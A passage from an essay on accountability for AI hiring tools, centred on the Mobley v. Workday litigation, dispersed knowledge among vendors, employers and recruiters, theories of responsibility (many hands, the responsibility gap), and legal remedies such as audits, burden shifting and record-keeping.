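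Courts do not take people's reasons on trust either. In American discrimination cases, an employer usually has to state a lawful reason for rejecting an applicant, who can then try to prove that it was a *pretext*, a false reason that hides the real one. The applicant's lawyers can question the recruiter under oath, look for earlier emails and compare how the recruiter treated others. Colleagues can also hold a recruiter to her stated reason in the next case, but they cannot hold anyone to a model's explanation unless the employer adopts it as its own.

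Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that a model's explanations are still valuable as evidence, because accountability has always depended on the account someone gives to others and not on hidden mental processes. On this view, even a reason invented afterwards reveals which considerations a model treats as acceptable. They trained three models on examples that broke ordinary norms of fairness and found that the models then gave more self-interested reasons, so an auditor could trace such a change back to the training data.

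This works when training changes the reasons a model gives for its decisions. In the hiring experiment, the models cited skills and experience throughout, as any respectable explanation of a hiring decision would, so their explanations would have given an auditor nothing to trace.

The double-standard objection is strongest as a warning that employers who stopped using a model because its explanations were false would return to recruiters whose explanations may also be false. Uhlmann and Cohen found a partial remedy for people. Participants who had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the candidates' gender did not discriminate. An employer could impose the same rule on a model by fixing the weight of each qualification in advance, though the model would still have to judge how well each candidate met it. To choose between the recruiter and the model, the employer would do better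 to compare their decisions on matched résumés than how convincingly they explain those decisions.

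## No single party who knows: automated hiring and Mobley v. Workday

Todd's employer could test the reason it had given him by changing the name on his résumé and running the model again. Many employers can't easily do this because they rent their hiring software. This is a case of dispersed knowledge, because the employer has the résumés but doesn't know how the software works, while the company that built it may have no right to look at the résumés. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit over such software, job applicants sued in 2023 and were still arguing in mid-2026 about who had the evidence they needed.

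### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) gives some of his examples. He applied for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor, and was turned down the next month. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected by 1:50.

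In June 2021, Mobley took his complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He later sued Workday, the one company that all his applications had in common, but none of the employers. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", as quoted in Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

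Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. If a qualified applicant has a 10 per cent chance of an interview each time, and the chances are independent, about 3 in 100,000 such applicants will be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance is 3 per cent, about 5 in 100 will. Workday has said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in less than five years, which means many people must have had long runs of bad luck. The timing of the reply, 1:50 in the morning, suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer may have been applying a simple filter set by the employer, such as a required certificate. Mobley can't tell from the outside which of these happened.

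### When a software vendor counts as an employer

American law forbids job discrimination by employers, employment agencies and the "agents" of employers. Workday argued that it only sold software and was none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as Mobley alleges, employers had delegated to it the rejection or advancement of candidates. She dismissed the claim that it was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers.

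At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it without telling customers. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable.

The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software takes no part in choosing whom to hire. If Mobley's account is right, Workday's tools are different because they recommend some candidates and reject others instead of simply applying the employer's criteria.

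Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Mobley had offered no facts to show that the company wanted this result, and under American law, knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She let him continue with a claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to. This claim is especially important when knowledge is dispersed, because a law that covered only intentional discrimination would not apply to a pattern nobody had noticed.

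### Finding out who was scored

In May 2025, after four more applicants had joined Mobley's case, Lin gave preliminary approval for a *collective action* over alleged age discrimination, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match. It picks out the skills in a job advertisement and in an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

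Workday replied that it recommends nobody, and that customers can switch its AI features off or ignore them. Lin answered that someone with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the employer made the final decision. She let the applicants proceed together but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

The next step was to work out who belonged to the group. In August 2025, Lin proposed a procedure in the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025). Each applicant would list every employer they had applied to through Workday, because Workday did not want to publish its customer list. An independent administrator would compare these names with Workday's confidential list of employers that had switched on its AI features. The lawyers would then ask any matching employers whether the software had recommended the applicant. Establishing that software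 had assessed someone would therefore involve the applicant, the administrator, Workday and an employer, and would still not explain the result.

The deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the law firms that represent the applicants. In June 2026 Lin also let the applicants use California's anti-discrimination law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She held that under this law Workday would be directly responsible for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers were liable. She also let stand a claim that the software treats signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for disability. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims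 under the federal age-discrimination law. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What each party knows

An invented case shows how a rejection can result from several decisions that nobody sees together. Ruth, who is 56, applies for a job in customer service. The hiring software uses another company's language model, which was trained mostly on recent text, where the older job titles on her résumé rarely appear. The software finds only a partial match and grades her "fair". The employer has switched on a feature that sorts applications by grade. The recruiter has one afternoon to review 300 applications, so she opens only those graded "good" or "strong", and the software sends everyone else a rejection.

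| Party | What it can say about the rejection | What it cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | What kinds of text the model learned from | Whether anyone used the model to grade Ruth |
| Software vendor | How the software compares skills and assigns grades | What the recruiter did with the grade |
| Employer | Which features it switched on and whom it hired | Why the software graded Ruth "fair" |
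| Recruiter | That she did not open applications graded "fair" | Whether Ruth was better than the people she interviewed |
| Ruth | What her old jobs involved | Whether software graded her at all |

If any one of these decisions had been different, a person might have read Ruth's application. The vendor can explain the grade, which alone did not exclude Ruth, and the recruiter can explain why she stopped at "good", though she assumed that the grades reflected people's skills. To find out that older applicants generally do badly, someone would need the grades, the recruiters' habits and everyone's ages. Perhaps nobody recorded the ages, which is why Lin suggested using graduation year as a rough guide.

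Workday's real position is similar. It can see which customers have switched on its AI features. With a customer's consent it can look up an applicant's grade, but its contracts otherwise bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data. Other companies' products may be involved too. Workday says that its Assessment Connector only links employers to outside AI tools, while Mobley alleges that the connector learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them.

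Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary secrecy, where a party could disclose what it knows but chooses not to. But even if all five parties in Ruth's case answered every question honestly, she would have no explanation until someone put the answers together, and nobody has that job. An investigator who did so might still face complexity opacity, because the supplier may not know why its model treats an old job title as a poor match. Even then, the investigator could show what happened to Ruth and whether it happened to other people her age.

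### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and Nguyen and colleagues still list it among the main barriers to holding anyone accountable for AI.

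Each party that contributed to Ruth's exclusion has a reasonable excuse. The supplier used recent text because there is so much of it. The vendor never told anyone to ignore "fair" candidates, the employer bought a popular product to cope with a flood of applications, and the recruiter did what she could in an afternoon. None of their actions would have excluded Ruth without the others. If we hold each party responsible only for what it knew and controlled, we may conclude that Ruth was seriously wronged but that no party did more than a trivial wrong.

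This seems wrong because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount that the parties must divide. Two people who each assume the other has locked a shop can both be fully to blame for leaving it open. The employer in Ruth's case could have asked the vendor how older applicants fare without understanding the model, and the vendor could have asked its customers whether recruiters read the applications graded "fair". Both can be blamed for not asking, even if neither could have found the answer alone.

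Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for defects and the operator for how they use it. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to what it encounters, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do later. Matthias concluded that nobody can then fairly be held responsible, and that society must either stop using these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

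In the problem of many hands, the parties could have prevented the harm by combining what they knew, but in Matthias's cases, even pooling everything they knew before the machine started work would not have let them predict what it would learn. The nearest example in the Workday case is the allegation about the Assessment Connector. If an employer's managers kept passing over older candidates without noticing, and the software learned to do the same, the prejudice would not have come from the vendor, and the employer would not have known that it was teaching the software anything.

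But this kind of harm was foreseeable. In the 2010s, Amazon abandoned a hiring program that had learned to mark down women's résumés, and Mobley's lawyers cited that episode in their complaint. A company that sells or buys such software today can't predict which group it will disadvantage or which words on a résumé will matter, but it knows that such bias happens. A restaurant that never checks its fridge can't foresee which customer will fall ill, and we still blame it when one does. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore seems to exist only for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to look for, and few of those are left in hiring.

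### Somebody decided that it was fit for use

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the idea that harm from software can be nobody's fault. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018), he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people always build or use it for a purpose and must have decided that it was adequate for that purpose. Even when we can't follow the calculations, we can examine that decision by asking what the system was for, what its makers assumed, how they tested it, and what happened when people used it.

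Kroll thinks critics are wrong to call a system incomprehensible, and that doing so helps its owners by drawing attention to the machine and away from the people who chose it. If a company applies a learning program to data without considering what the result should capture, its inability to explain the outcome is a choice, which Kroll calls "malpractice". He also objects to treating biased results as unforeseeable side effects, because this excuses the failure in advance. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still hold them to a standard of care.

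This is a convincing answer to Matthias. People can test a hiring program before using it, and keep checking which applicants it favours, without having to predict what it will learn. The answer works less well against the problem of many hands, because in Ruth's case nobody made a single decision that the system was fit for use. The supplier judged its model fit for handling text in general, the vendor judged it fit for comparing skills, the employer judged the vendor's product fit for its own vacancies, and the recruiter judged the grades fit for deciding what to read. Each party after the supplier relied on the judgment before its own, and nobody judged whether the whole arrangement chose fairly between people of different ages.

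Small employers may also have too few applicants to check whether the software disadvantages older people. Suppose a firm gets 20 applications from people over 40 and 20 from younger people, and the software advances 6 of the older applicants and 10 of the younger ones. The rates are 30 and 50 per cent, but chance could easily produce that gap. With 2,000 people in each group, the same gap would almost certainly not be due to chance. The vendor could get samples that large by combining many customers' records, if its contracts allowed it.

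It would be unfair to blame the small firm as if it had known about a pattern it could not have detected. But it chose to let the software sort people, benefited from the time saved, and could have insisted on seeing results from the vendor's other customers before it signed. It therefore seems fair to expect the firm to help find out what happened and put things right for the applicants, even if it did nothing wicked. Kroll would probably go further and say that a firm should not use a tool without evidence that it works. That standard is demanding, since few employers have ever tested their own recruiters, but it is more reasonable for software because a vendor can test one product on behalf of thousands of customers.

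### Proving discrimination with other people's evidence

To win a disparate-impact claim, Mobley and the other applicants must show that a protected group does significantly worse, identify a practice, and show that it causes the difference. The defendant doesn't have to justify the practice until the applicants have shown all this, and almost all the evidence they need belongs to other parties.

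The applicants first asked Workday for the group membership of the people in the data it had used to test its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and in May 2025 the magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, accepted this in a discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A year later she ruled on two larger requests, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. One was for the data from Workday's bias tests. Beeler refused it because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which made them confidential. Workday had said publicly that it runs such tests, but she held that merely mentioning them did not waive its right to keep the results private.

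The applicants also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler denied this request too, because Workday had no legal right to demand those records from its customers and so did not control them. But some employers had already told the applicants to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

She did order Workday to hand over reports that it had prepared for the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same hiring tools itself, so here the vendor is also the employer. The reports may show whether it had reason to suspect a problem with race or sex. They probably won't help the collective action much, because the standard federal workforce report does not record age.

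The ruling on the customers' records depended heavily on a contract. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that Workday's standard agreement gives the customer ownership of its data. There is a good reason for this, since it protects applicants' privacy. But the companies that wrote and signed the agreement also decided, in effect, how hard it would be for applicants to prove discrimination, and no applicant had a say.

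Even full access might not be enough. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) studied how victims could prove their case after accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. They expected that even an expert with the defendant's full cooperation, including its documents, training data and logs, would face serious technical difficulties. Disparate impact is easier to prove in this respect, because the applicants don't have to explain how the software produced a grade if they can show that its grades lower older people's chances. An American law from 1991 also lets people who sue over race or sex treat a whole hiring process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The rule does not extend to age claims, so it could help Mobley with his race claim but not someone like Ruth.

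### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

One remedy is to shift the burden of proof. In the European Union, people who claim job discrimination only have to establish facts that suggest it, and the employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. In the Danfoss case of 1989, the Court of Justice held that if workers could not understand a pay system, and women showed that they earned less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. In 2012 the same court ruled on a claim by Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a company's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it.

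This rule does not require applicants to know which party has the evidence. An employer that expects to bear the burden has a reason to get test results from its vendor before a dispute begins. But Meister still needed some initial facts, and a person who doesn't know that software graded her may have none. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have gone further. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, contain similar presumptions and treat software as a product. But they cover harms such as injury and damaged property, so they would not help someone who lost a job to a biased program.

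Making vendors liable, as Lin's rulings allow, puts pressure on the party that designed the software and can correct it for every customer at once. Vendor liability also matters because a fault in shared software can affect the same applicant at one employer after another. But a vendor can blame its customers, and Lin expects Workday may argue that any disparity comes from employers' own preferences. The law could let an applicant recover the full amount from either company and leave the two of them, who have the contract and the records, to decide how to split it. Employers should remain liable too. As one lawyer told Sellers's publication, an employer is liable for its vendor's mistakes even if the vendor advertises its product as free of bias.

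Audits can produce the missing evidence before anyone sues. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and they have published a summary. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability, so the required audits would not have given Mobley evidence for two of his three claims. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

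An audit can also miss discrimination if it combines several employers. Sellers mentions research from Stanford University which found that a tool can pass an audit overall and still systematically screen people out. An invented example with two employers shows how this can happen:

| | Men moved forward | Women moved forward |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Employer B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
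| Both together | 180 of 300 (60%) | 190 of 300 (63%) |

Women do slightly better than men in the combined figures because most of them applied to the employer that moves nearly everyone forward. At employer A, they do much worse than men. The vendor may see only the bottom row, and each employer only its own. A useful audit needs all three rows, and Beeler's ruling gives companies a reason to have their lawyers run any further tests in private. Keeping tests private has some merit, since companies might test less if every bad result could end up in court. But a company should not be able to reassure the public with tests that nobody else is allowed to see, and a separate duty to publish results would prevent that.

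Record-keeping duties are less ambitious but may help the most, because none of the other remedies works if the data no longer exist. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for at least four years. CDF Labor Law notes that a court or agency may also infer that a practice harmed a protected group if the employer failed to keep the records that would show it. This gives employers a reason to preserve evidence they might otherwise delete. The records will still be spread across many companies, so someone needs the power to collect them.

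A government agency is the obvious candidate to assemble the evidence, because it can demand records from both the vendor and its customers. The EEOC supported Mobley in a written submission to the court, although Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never itself sued an employer over the use of AI. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close all such investigations. Applicants can still bring these claims themselves, but they have lost the help of the one federal body whose job included assembling this evidence.

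### Newer suits

Other applicants have since sued different defendants under different laws. In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan over its use of hiring software made by iCIMS. Suing the employer avoids the question of whether a vendor is an agent, and the employer has its own applicants' records. But Harper may still need information from iCIMS to learn how the software ranked them.

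In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software scores how well candidates match a job. They argue that its assessments are *consumer reports* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks on job applicants. They do not claim discrimination, and Eightfold denies wrongdoing. If the applicants are right, an employer that wants to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy, and she can dispute any mistakes in it. Ruth would then learn that software had graded her "fair" and could point out that it had misread her old job titles. She would not need statistics about thousands of other people, or a lawyer to work out which company to ask.
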